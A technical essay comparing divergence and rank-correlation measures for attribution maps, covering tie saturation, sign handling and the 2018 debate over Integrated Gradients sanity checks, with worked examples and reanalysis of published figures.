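Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids zeros by comparing each map with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each map, P and Q, with their average, M. M is positive wherever either map is, so the formula needs no smoothing constant. Swapping the maps leaves the result unchanged. Neither P nor Q can be more than twice M at any pixel, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, or 1 bit. For the vertical bar's map and a blank map of nine pixels, KL divergence is 1.5 in one direction and 26 in the other, while Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.40.

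The drawback is that all pairs of maps without overlap get the same score. If P and Q share no pixels, then M is half of P wherever P is positive and half of Q wherever Q is positive. Every logarithm is then ln 2, and so is the divergence. The vertical bar's map therefore scores ln 2 against a copy shifted sideways by any distance. If two maps are each spread evenly over the same number of pixels, the divergence is ln 2 times the fraction of each map's pixels that the other does not use.

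Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same softmax problem as KL divergence. For small differences it is about a quarter of KL divergence, so the unrelated maps with a standard deviation of 0.01 would score 0.000025. Like KL divergence, it has no fixed chance value. Under the Gamma model, a derivation like the earlier one gives ln 2 + ψ(k + 1) − ψ(2k + 1) for unrelated maps, which is 0.56 nats for k = 0.1, 0.19 for k = 1 and 0.02 for k = 10.

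This changes how one should read the chest X-ray result of Stefani and colleagues, a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82 with a Pearson correlation of −0.01. They define Jensen-Shannon similarity as 1 minus the divergence in base 2, but their published figures do not fit that definition. They also report a chi-square similarity of 0.87, which is 1 minus the sum of (P − Q)²/(P + Q). The base-2 divergence is at most half that sum, so the Jensen-Shannon similarity should be at least about 0.94. The published 0.82 does fit 1 minus the square root of the divergence in nats. The Jensen-Shannon function in SciPy, a common Python library, returns that square root by default.

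On this reading, two unrelated Gamma maps with k = 7.5 would have a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82, a chi-square similarity of 0.875 and a Pearson correlation of 0. These maps are fairly flat, with 17% of the total on the highest tenth of pixels. Matching the first two figures counts as one piece of evidence, because for small differences each nearly determines the other. Still, the scores can arise without the model finding the region that the radiologist looked at. If both maps were concentrated on the same part of the X-ray, both would be above their average there, and the Pearson correlation should be clearly positive.

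Reporting both measures, as Stefani and colleagues did, makes such a check possible. *Challenging the Black Box* (2024), an evaluation of attribution maps for agriculture and forestry, also pairs Pearson correlation with Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### The case for keeping a divergence

A divergence depends on how much more important one feature is than another, information that ranks discard. Suppose one map gives three features 90%, 9% and 1% of the total, and another gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. The Spearman correlation is 1 because both maps put the features in the same order, but the KL divergence is 0.58 because the first map attributes the output almost entirely to one feature and the second spreads it over all three.

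*Multimodal Continuous Visual Attention Mechanisms* (Farinhas, Martins and Aguiar, 2021) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of Spearman correlation to compare human attention with the attention of models that answer questions about images. A model's attention is the set of weights it places on regions of the image. The human maps came from people who saw a blurred image and sharpened the parts they needed to answer the question. The models' softmax gives every region some positive weight, so most regions have tiny values, and the authors argue that a rank-based measure is poorly suited to such maps.

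Ordinary attention over a grid had a divergence of 0.64 from the human maps, compared with 0.59 for attention shaped as a single smooth blob and 0.54 for a mixture of up to four blobs. The argument about tiny values is sound, but these results do not test it, because the paper reports no Spearman correlations for the same maps. It also has no blank or shuffled baseline, so part of the improvement could come from smoother maps having a lower divergence by chance. The unit is also uncertain, because one example image has a divergence of 0.71, which is more than ln 2, so the figures cannot be in plain nats.

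Pearson correlation also takes account of magnitude, so a divergence is not needed for that. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when an open language model's attributions can stand in for a closed model's, found squared Pearson correlation much more stable than Spearman when many attributions were close to zero. But KL divergence has one advantage, because its two directions separate the features that Q leaves out from those it adds. Bylinskii and colleagues note that Pearson correlation cannot distinguish these two kinds of error.

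The best evidence that KL divergence can be informative comes from a study of reading. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 people who read 32 film plots of 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. They converted the gaze counts into a share for each word and computed the KL divergence from the readers' shares to the attention of three kinds of neural network. For each kind, they took the nine best models and counted how many chose the right one of five answers for each plot.

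| Kind of network | Accuracy of the nine models' majority vote | Spearman between KL to human gaze and number of correct models |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads word by word) | 84% | −0.73 |
| CNN (reads short stretches of words) | 83% | −0.72 |
| XLNet (a pretrained transformer) | 91% | −0.16, not significant |

For the two older kinds of network, attention was closer to human gaze on the plots where more models answered correctly. The most accurate kind showed no clear relation between similarity to gaze and correct answers. Sood and colleagues conclude that a network whose attention resembles human attention does not necessarily perform best.

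The design makes the strong correlations look somewhat stronger than they would on ordinary texts. The researchers picked 16 plots on which most LSTM and CNN models failed and 16 on which most succeeded, leaving out cases in between, and different people read the two sets. For XLNet, nearly all models answered nearly every question correctly, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate with KL divergence. The study used no second measure of similarity between gaze and attention, so the same relation might have appeared with rank correlation.

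The KL values averaged only about 0.02. Either the models' shares were typically within about 20% of the readers', which is surprisingly close, or the software divided each KL divergence by the number of words, in which case the true values would be about 4.5 nats for a 225-word plot. The relation with accuracy would be much the same either way, because the plots were of similar length and dividing every value by a similar number hardly changes their order.

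## What Spearman rank correlation measures and the arguments for it

Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the features by importance. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904. According to *Comparison of Values of Pearson's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients*, he adapted Pearson's coefficient to variables that cannot be measured quantitatively. Attribution scores are already numbers, so researchers need another reason to replace them with ranks, which discard the sizes of the scores.

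### Ranks, ties and two formulas

To compute the coefficient, the analyst sorts the d features of each map by score and gives the lowest rank 1 and the highest rank d. Features with equal scores share the average of the ranks they take up, so four features in places 3 to 6 all get 4.5. If R and S are the ranks in the two maps, the coefficient is their Pearson correlation:

ρ = covariance of R and S / (standard deviation of R × standard deviation of S)

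When neither map has ties, a shorter formula gives the same result:

ρ = 1 − 6 × sum of (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)² / (d × (d² − 1))

Without ties, each list contains the numbers 1 to d once, so both have variance (d² − 1)/12. The average squared difference between the ranks equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Solving for the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the short formula.

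Ties lower the variance of the ranks, which makes the short formula wrong, so SOWISO's online course notes *Association and Correlation* restrict it to data without tied ranks. The error is often small. In the forum post *How does Stata handle ties in Spearman correlation*, a researcher with data on 15 raters got 0.5803 from the short formula and 0.5731 from the statistics program Stata, although both calculations used average ranks.

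Attribution maps can have far more ties than that. In the vertical bar's map of nine pixels, the two 2s share rank 8.5 and the seven zeros share rank 4. The horizontal bar's map has the same ranks on different pixels. The correct correlation between the two maps is −0.29, but the short formula gives 0.33, which wrongly indicates mild agreement.

### What leaves the score unchanged

Spearman correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing change to either map's scores, because the ranks stay the same. Such changes include multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant, taking logarithms of positive scores, sum normalisation, and softmax at any temperature. Using Spearman therefore avoids most of the decisions that changed KL divergence by orders of magnitude in the earlier examples. Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018) point out in *Statistical dependence*, a survey of correlation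 measures, that Pearson correlation is not preserved by every strictly increasing change.

Two common steps affect the result because they are not strictly increasing. Setting negative scores to zero makes them tie. Taking absolute values moves strongly negative scores from the bottom of the order to the top.

Reordering the features the same way in both maps also has no effect, so the coefficient doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. The vertical bar's map scores −0.29 against a copy of itself moved one column to the left, the same score it gets against the horizontal bar. KL divergence and Pearson correlation share this limitation.

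### An example with six features

Map A divides its total among six features. Map B keeps A's order but spreads the total more evenly, map C reverses the order of A's three smallest shares, and map D swaps the two largest.

| Map | Shares | Ranks | Spearman with A | KL from A (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04, 0.01 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.07, 0.03 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.110 |
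| C | 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 | 6, 5, 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.771 | 0.146 |
| D | 0.25, 0.50, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04, 0.01 | 5, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.943 | 0.173 |

There are no ties, so the short formula applies. In C, two features are two places away from their ranks in A, so the squared differences add up to 8 and ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (6 × 35) = 0.771. In D, two features are one place away, so the sum is 2 and ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) = 0.943.

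By Spearman, D is closer to A than C is. By KL divergence, C is closer. Both maps amount to exchanging two of A's shares, since reversing the three smallest leaves the middle one in place. When two features with shares p and q trade places, the KL divergence is

(p − q) × ln(p/q)

This is 0.07 × ln 8 = 0.146 for C and 0.25 × ln 2 = 0.173 for D. D moves a quarter of the total to a different feature, whereas C moves only 7%. Spearman depends only on how many places the features moved. The two features in C moved twice as far as those in D, and Spearman squares these distances, so the penalty for C is four times as large.

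C is only slightly closer than D by KL divergence. If A's smallest share were 0.005 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to the third feature, C's divergence would rise to 0.21 and D would be closer by both measures. KL divergence depends on the ratio between two shares as well as the amount moved, so very small shares can affect it a good deal too.

Ranks discard magnitude, so B's correlation with A is 1 even though B's most important feature has 30% of the total attribution and A's has 50%. An almost flat map would also score 1 if its features were in the same order as A's, although its KL divergence from A would be 0.47, well over twice D's.

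The formula also has d³ in the denominator, so the penalty for a given swap shrinks quickly as maps get larger. Swapping the top two of 784 pixels lowers the Spearman correlation by less than a ten-millionth, even if those two pixels hold most of the total attribution. The KL divergence between the original and swapped maps depends only on those two pixels' shares of the total.

### Whether an attribution is a ranking

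Fel and colleagues chose Spearman because "a feature attribution consists of ranking the features" to which the model's decision is most sensitive. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) had already made this argument in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, where they altered images imperceptibly so that the attribution map changed but the predicted class did not. They called rank correlation a natural way to measure the change because attribution methods rank all the features. They also counted how many of the top k features stayed in the top k, since often only those are of interest. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* still reports both kinds of measure.

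This argument is convincing when people use only the order. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, note that many applications show users a short ranked list of features, so small changes that preserve the order may not matter. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, participants had to recognise the object in an image while a website uncovered pixels in order of their scores, so doubling the top score would not have changed what they saw. But they saw only the highest-ranked pixels, which favours a measure of the top features over a correlation across all of them.

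Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues also argue that a mistake about a highly important feature should count for more than one about a modestly important feature. Spearman doesn't weight mistakes by importance. In the six-feature example, the mistake about the top two features lowers the correlation by 0.057, and the mistake among the bottom three lowers it by 0.229.

The main objection is that a ranking is only one of the things a user can derive from attribution scores. Ghorbani and colleagues used the sizes of the scores when they designed their attacks. One attack reduces the scores of the features that were originally the top k, and another shifts the map's centre of mass, which they say often captures the user's attention. They probably did this partly for convenience, because a gradient-based attack needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and ranks do not.

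For some methods, the size of a score has an exact meaning. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the class score S between the baseline b and the input x. This follows from the chain rule, because S changes along the straight path from b to x at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂S/∂xᵢ. A score of 3 therefore means that the method assigns 3 units of the change to that feature. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, follows a similar conservation rule.

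Ranking discards this information, and sometimes a decision depends on it. Suppose that two linear models each give a loan applicant 10 points, that the bank lends at 6 points or more, and that the maps divide the points in the proportions of A and B. The top feature contributes 5 points in the first model and 3 in the second. Without it, the applicant would be refused under the first model, with 5 points, but still get the loan under the second, with 7. The two maps have a Spearman correlation of 1, even though the feature decided the outcome only in the first model.

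Raw gradients are not shares of such a total, so discarding their sizes is easier to defend. The sizes still show, however, how much more sensitive the output is to one pixel than to another.

### Scores on different scales

A second argument is that scores from different methods mean different things, so only their order can be compared. Tan makes a version of this argument for comparing predicted attribution maps with the original images, because the two may differ by orders of magnitude. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues develop the argument in more detail, using models for which the correct attributions are known.

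One of their models is logistic regression. Its log odds (the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other) is a sum of weights times feature values, plus a constant, so each product is the exact contribution of one feature. They compared these contributions with the scores from LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI) on 20 tabular datasets. LPI replaces one feature's value with values from other rows of the table and averages the change in the output. They argue that LPI scores cannot be compared directly with additive scores because they are not additive themselves, but that the ranks can be compared.

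Ranks have an advantage when one map is an unknown, non-linear but increasing function of the other. For instance, squaring all of A's shares leaves its Spearman correlation with the original at 1 but lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.97. Ranks are unnecessary if the maps differ only in scale, because dividing each map by its total removes a constant factor, and so does Pearson correlation. Multiplying a map by a positive number also leaves cosine similarity unchanged, since it measures the angle between two maps, although the paper warns that differences in scale might drastically affect it.

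The paper's illustration does not require ranks either. The correct scores are (0.32, 0.20, 0.42), and the two candidate explanations are (0.21, 0.10, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.30, 0.12). Spearman gives 1 and −1, while cosine similarity gives 0.99 and about 0.81, so the second candidate still appears fairly similar to the correct scores. But Pearson correlation gives 0.999 and −0.999. Pearson and Spearman separate the candidates more clearly because both subtract the mean of each map, and the ranking adds almost nothing.

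LPI is also more comparable to the correct contributions than the argument assumes. For logistic regression, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value and its value in this row. These scores do add up, and they are in log odds, like the correct contributions. The difference is that LPI uses the feature's average as its baseline instead of zero.

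Ranking does not remove a difference in baseline. The paper's logistic regression results under three ways of rescaling the input features are consistent with this derivation.

| Rescaling of the inputs | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised (average becomes 0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Robust (median becomes 0) | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Min-max (minimum becomes 0) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

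The numbers are average Spearman correlations with the correct contributions. LPI does best when zero is the average and worst when zero is the minimum. The derivation does not fully explain these results, since it predicts nearly perfect agreement for standardised features and the average correlation was only 0.55. Yes-or-no columns, which the researchers did not standardise, may account for some of the gap.

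The choice of measure also changed which method ranked first. With standardised inputs, LPI had the highest average Spearman correlation for both logistic regression and naive Bayes, but LIME came first for both models by cosine and by Euclidean similarity. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues attribute LPI's drop from first place to its scores not being additive. However, the log odds in both models is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, so LPI's scores are additive too.

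### Sparse maps and extreme scores

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* argues that sparse, non-normal maps should be compared by rank. Non-normality itself is a weak reason to use ranks, but a better one is that a few extreme values can dominate a Pearson correlation.

Tjøstheim and colleagues demonstrate this with 500 simulated pairs of numbers whose true correlation is −0.5. Adding just three outliers changed the sample's Pearson correlation from −0.53 to −0.36, but changed its Spearman correlation only from −0.52 to −0.49.

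A robust measure limits the influence of outliers. This is appropriate for a survey, where outliers are often errors, but in an attribution map the few extreme scores are usually the result the analyst wanted. If five pixels out of 50,176 account for most of a prediction, a measure that gives them little weight leaves out most of the main finding.

The order of the remaining features may be mostly noise. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares predicted influences between features inside an image-generating model with the measured effects. For features that process the text prompt, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76 and the median Spearman correlation was 0.56. Predictions and measurements agreed well for strong influences, but among weaker ones the measured effect varied about tenfold for the same predicted value, so noise determined their order. Weak scores can lower the rank correlation between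 two attribution maps in the same way, though *DifFRACT*'s comparison was not between two maps of one input.

Sparsity also causes a problem because zeros are tied in the ranking. *A Note about* (2018) shows that zeros shared by two maps push their rank correlation towards 1, so sparsity is an odd reason to prefer rank correlation.

The recognition experiment also gives some idea of what a low rank correlation means in practice. Its human maps came from ClickMe, a game in which players mark the parts of an image that help identify it. Occlusion maps, which are made by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording the drop in the model's confidence, often had a correlation of about zero with the human maps. So did maps from ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples.

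| Source of the map | Rank correlation with human maps | Images recognised | Average pixels revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ClickMe) | – | 81% | 3,007 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Mostly weakly positive | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | Often near zero | 75% | 3,146 |
| ProtoPNet | Often near zero | 88% | 4,662 |

People recognised objects about as well from maps that ranked the pixels quite differently. An object may have several recognisable parts, so two maps that start with different parts can both be useful. ProtoPNet's rate was higher partly because the researchers revealed more of the image for it.

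### A bounded score with a fixed zero

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues add that a correlation always lies between −1 and 1 and has an interpretable direction and strength. The zero point is particularly useful because unrelated maps have an average correlation of zero, whereas KL divergence has no fixed value for them. If an analyst shuffles the features of one map at random, each rank is equally likely to land on any feature, so the covariance averages exactly zero. This is true for any number of features and any distribution of scores, except for a blank map, whose ranks are all equal, so the formula divides zero by zero.

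Pearson correlation is also bounded and has the same fixed zero. The fixed zero is a good reason to prefer either correlation to an uncalibrated KL divergence, but it is not a reason to convert scores to ranks.

Researchers also disagree about what a negative value means. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues keep the sign, which can be informative. On one insurance dataset, SHAP's average correlation with the correct contributions was −0.30, so SHAP tended to rank important features below unimportant ones. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) compares attributions before and after changing words in a text. It sets all negative correlations to zero, arguing that they make no sense for a difference in ranks and spuriously lower the average. Fel and colleagues define the distance between two maps as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation.

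As a result, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues give a map and its exact reverse the worst possible score, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* gives them the same score as unrelated maps, and Fel and colleagues give them a distance of 0, as if they were identical. Replacing negative values with zero also means that unrelated maps no longer average zero, because negative chance results no longer cancel the positive ones. For a 20-word text, their average becomes about 0.09.

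Two maps can be related even if their Spearman correlation is zero. Tjøstheim and colleagues drew 500 values of X from a normal distribution and set Y to X² plus noise. Y depended heavily on X, but the Spearman correlation was −0.03 because Y rises as X moves away from zero in either direction. Signed and absolute attributions can be related in the same way. The vertical bar's map of model weights has two scores of 2 and two of −2, and its rank correlation with its own absolute values is exactly 0.

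Pure noise also produces a rank correlation of zero, which matters in randomisation checks, where a low score counts as a pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) proves that random attributions minimise the expected rank correlation as long as the expected covariance is not negative. An attribution method that returned random numbers would therefore get an ideal score on such a check, even though its maps contained no information about the model.

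## How ties, signs and unimportant features affect the rank correlation

Spearman correlation weights all features equally, regardless of importance. Most attribution maps have a few large scores and many small ones, so the order of the small scores can determine the result.

Two invented pairs of maps show how large this effect can be. Each map has 50,176 pixels, and about 500 of them (1%) hold nearly all of the attribution.

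In the first pair, the two maps rank the top 1% of pixels in the same order, but their orders for the other 99% are unrelated. If the maps disagree in this way only within a block of consecutive ranks that contains a share h of all pixels, the correlation is 1 − h³, because the ranks inside the block have h² times the variance of the full ranking and apply to a share h of the pixels. With h = 0.99, the correlation is 0.03.

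In the second pair, the top 1% of pixels in one map are the bottom 1% in the other, and the remaining 99% are in the same order in both. If a share g of the pixels moves from the top to the bottom, each of them shifts by 1 − g of the ranking's length, and each of the others shifts by g. The squared shifts average g(1 − g), so the short formula gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6g(1 − g), or 0.94 when g = 0.01.

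Someone who looks only at the highlighted pixels would call the first pair of maps identical and the second contradictory. Real pairs are rarely this extreme, because their small scores usually agree in part.

### Tie saturation

When the unimportant features score exactly zero in both maps, rank correlation can make unrelated maps look almost identical. Suppose a fraction f of the features scores zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and in unrelated order. To simplify the calculation, we divide the ranks by d, the number of features, so they run from 0 to 1.

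The zeros share the average rank f/2, and the non-zero scores have an average rank of (1 + f)/2, which is higher by exactly one half. Since the non-zero scores are in unrelated order, only this gap between the two groups contributes to the covariance:

covariance = f(1 − f)/4

The variance of the ranks contains the same gap plus the spread of the non-zero ranks:

variance = f(1 − f)/4 + (1 − f)³/12

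Dividing the first by the second and simplifying gives

ρ = 3f / (1 + f + f²)

| Share of features that are zero in both maps | Spearman correlation of otherwise unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.857 |
| 80% | 0.984 |
| 95% | 0.999 |

A simulation in *A Note about* is consistent with this. It used pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit, and the rank correlation was above 0.8 once half of the entries were zero in both vectors.

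Statisticians have studied the same problem in insurance and weather data, where most policyholders make no claim and many days have no rain. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*, give a general formula for the correlation when many values are zero. When both maps share the same fraction f of zeros and their other values are unrelated, it reduces to 3f(1 − f). The highest value such maps can reach is 1 − f³, because this version of the coefficient does not correct its denominator for ties. Dividing the first expression by the second gives 3f/(1 + f + f²) again.

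Zeros also limit how low the correlation can go. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) derive this lower limit as well in *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data*, correcting an earlier published formula. With average ranks, two maps that are each 80% zeros and share no non-zero pixels score −0.25, the lowest score possible for two maps with that many zeros. The maps of the vertical and horizontal bars score −0.29 for the same reason.

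Tied zeros inflate the rank correlation only when they fall in the same places in both maps, as they often do in two maps of one image. Two Integrated Gradients maps share a zero at every pixel that equals the baseline, even if the maps come from different networks, and two Grad-CAM maps can share large regions of zeros. If the zeros fall in unrelated places, the average correlation is still 0, as it is for shuffled maps.

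The rank correlation also depends on how the software ranks ties. The standard method gives each tied feature the average of the ranks they occupy together, but a common shortcut is to sort the scores and number them in order. Tied features then get different ranks, in an order that may be arbitrary or may follow their position in the image. The next table shows the results of the formulas above for maps in which 80% of the pixels are zero in both.

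| Treatment of the zeros | Otherwise unrelated maps | Identical maps |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.98 | 1 |
| Random order, drawn separately for each map | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Order of position in the image | 0.99 | 1 |
| Left out of the comparison | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row separates the two cases clearly.

### The 2018 dispute over Integrated Gradients

Tie saturation was central to a dispute about whether Integrated Gradients maps depend on what a network has learned. The dispute began with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They ran an early version of their randomisation check on one network trained on photographs and two trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). At each step, they averaged the Spearman correlation over 200 images.

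Like Ghorbani and colleagues, they chose Spearman because they saw an explanation mainly as a ranking. Integrated Gradients maps for the digits barely changed, even when the network's weights were random. They concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. They conjectured that a network's architecture already picks out simple structure such as edges, and cited earlier work that classified digits with a 2% error rate using features from an untrained convolutional network.

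Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied the same year in *A Note about*. They traced the result to two choices in the workshop paper's analysis. It used a black image as the baseline, so every black pixel scored zero, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black. It also took absolute values, which put those zeros at the bottom of both rankings. By the formula above, unrelated maps would then have a correlation of 0.984.

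Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits and changed one choice at a time.

| Scores | Pixels | Correlation with the original map after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute | Only those that are not black in the image | About 0.4 |
| Signed | All | 0.0 |

Keeping the signs removes the effect even though the zeros are still there. If half of the non-zero scores are negative, the zeros rank in the middle, level with the average of the non-zero scores. The gap between the two groups disappears, and with it the covariance. More generally, suppose that a share p of the non-zero scores is positive in one map and a share q in the other. A derivation like the earlier one gives, for otherwise unrelated maps,

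ρ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) × 3f / (1 + f + f²)

A network with random weights produces positive and negative scores about equally often, so q is about 0.5 on average and the correlation is about 0, whatever p is. Unrelated maps with signed scores can still correlate when both are mostly positive, as they may be when an analyst compares two attribution methods on one confident prediction. If 80% of features score zero in both maps and 90% of the other scores are positive in each map, the correlation is 0.63.

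### Why the correlation settled at 0.42

The middle row of the table has no black pixels to cause ties, so its result needs a different explanation. With a black baseline, an Integrated Gradients score is the pixel's brightness times an average gradient. Randomizing the output layer makes the gradient effectively random, but the brightness is the same in both maps.

If one pixel is at full brightness and another is a tenth as bright, the fainter pixel ranks higher only if its gradient is more than ten times as large. If the gradients are normally distributed around zero, this happens about 6% of the time. Two maps with unrelated gradients therefore put these two pixels in the same order 88% of the time, compared with 50% for two pixels of equal brightness.

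Sundararajan and Taly checked this by multiplying each digit by two random vectors and correlating the absolute values of the products. The average correlation was 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437, which is about the level at which the correlation for the randomised networks had settled. So 0.42 is the chance value for this measure on these images. It would be different for other images, and close to 0 for digits drawn with uniform brightness.

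This explains the correlation of 0.42, but it also supports part of the original complaint. If two maps correlate only because they come from the same image, then an absolute Integrated Gradients map partly shows the image itself.

Adebayo and colleagues drew that conclusion in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the longer paper that replaced the workshop paper and addressed the reply. They too multiplied images by random vectors, this time using photographs, and found that the image dominated the product. They suggested that methods approximating input times gradient might "mostly return the input" when the gradients are noisy.

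### What the later papers made of the reply

The longer paper reports Spearman correlation both with and without absolute values. For Integrated Gradients, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute correlation and two measures of visual similarity stayed high. Adebayo and colleagues no longer treated the method as simply insensitive to the weights, and instead described a discrepancy between visual perception and ranking. They warned that a viewer could mistake maps from a badly damaged network for genuine ones.

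They did not add a correlation over non-black pixels alone, but they tested their measures by comparing maps with random noise, using 50 photographs. The average rank correlations were all within 0.001 of zero. This check could not have revealed tie saturation, because random noise has no exact zeros and is not computed from the same image as the map.

Sundararajan and Taly were right that a correlation near 1 was bound to appear for any two networks on the digits. However, their reply covers only Integrated Gradients and MNIST, and they said explicitly that it does not show that attribution methods are trustworthy. Photographs have far fewer pixels that exactly equal a black baseline, so ties probably explain little of the similarity there, and the shared brightness is a more likely cause. The practical warning still applies to anyone who shows users unsigned heatmaps.

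In their reply, Sundararajan and Taly observed that as they randomised the network, its score for the original label collapsed and the total of the Integrated Gradients map approached zero. Neither side's correlations could measure this change, because ranks ignore the overall size of the values. Rescaling every map to the same range of brightness also hides it in pictures.

A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), removed the brightness factor by computing Integrated Gradients without multiplying by the input. On a network for photographs, the Spearman correlation was close to zero once the last layer was randomized, and it stayed there. This fits the explanation, but it is strong evidence only if the scores were absolute values, because signed correlations had fallen to zero even with the multiplication.

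Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that absolute values may have skewed some of the original results. They add that even a perfect attribution method should produce somewhat similar maps before and after the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a score near zero in both cases.

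They illustrate this by randomising everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. The outlines of a fish and of a golf flagstick stayed prominent in the maps, while a lake surface and grass stayed unimportant. They note that this consistency keeps similarity scores well above zero, especially when the maps use absolute scores.

Pixels of this kind usually have tiny scores instead of exact zeros. If their order is unrelated in the two maps, the correlation is 3f(1 − f), the same as for ties in random order. When they make up 80% of the map, the correlation is 0.48, compared with 0.98 for exact zeros. Replacing zeros with scores as small as 0.000000000001 can therefore halve the rank correlation, even though it makes no difference to anyone reading the map.

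### Noise among small scores

Tiny scores can also make similar maps look different, as in the pair of maps with a correlation of 0.03. This happens because tiny scores are crowded together. A small change in a feature's score moves it past every feature whose score lies between its old and new values, so its rank changes most where scores are densest.

Suppose that 90% of 50,176 pixels have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1% of the maximum, and the other 10% are spread evenly above that. Changing a typical pixel's score by 0.1% of the maximum then moves it about 4,500 places in the ranking if it is in the lower group, and about five if it is in the upper group.

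*BatchEval* (2024), a study of language models as graders of text, includes a theorem that for a small disturbance of fixed size, the expected Spearman correlation between the original and disturbed scores is highest when the scores are spread evenly over their range. Attribution maps with most of their scores near zero are far from evenly spread.

*DifFRACT* shows the effect in measured data, in the gap between its Pearson and Spearman correlations. In each of 86 cases, the researchers switched off 30 internal features of the image-generating model one at a time and compared the measured effects on the others with the effects they had predicted. This gave up to 870 pairs of numbers per case.

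| Part of the model | Cases | Median Pearson | Median Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes the image | 51 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Processes the text prompt | 35 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The predictions are about equally good in both parts by Pearson correlation, so the larger gap for text reflects the noisy order of the weaker influences. As a rough guide, the formula 1 − h³ gives 0.56 when the order is random among 76% of the pairs (h = 0.76) and perfect among the rest. Real noise fades gradually as influences get stronger.

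The researchers left out pairs in which both numbers were below 10⁻¹², so shared zeros cannot have inflated the Spearman correlation. They also used only the 30 most influential features in each case, so even the "weak" influences were among the stronger ones in the model. A comparison over all features might well show a larger gap. A higher Pearson correlation doesn't mean the predictions are good throughout, because a few strong pairs account for most of it.

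A low rank correlation can also reflect real disagreement. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) examines scores for how much each training example, rather than each pixel, influenced a prediction. It compares fast approximations of this influence with the effect of retraining without the example. On two image datasets, the Spearman correlation was higher when the comparison included only examples whose retraining effect was distinguishable from noise, but it was still weak, so noise explained only part of the disagreement.

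Averaging is one way to reduce the noise. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions, ranks the regions in each image by attribution, and averages the ranks over a dataset. It then compares the averages by Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation would rank the averages again, so a tiny gap between two regions would count as much as a large one. Spearman gave similar overall trends, and Pearson was only slightly more stable when regions were nearly tied, so the choice matters much less after averaging than for single maps with thousands of pixels. Other studies add a measure of the top-ranked features, as *Time to Focus* (2022) does for time series.

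### What a study has to report

"Spearman correlation between the maps" leaves at least four choices unspecified, and each can change the score by 0.5 or more.

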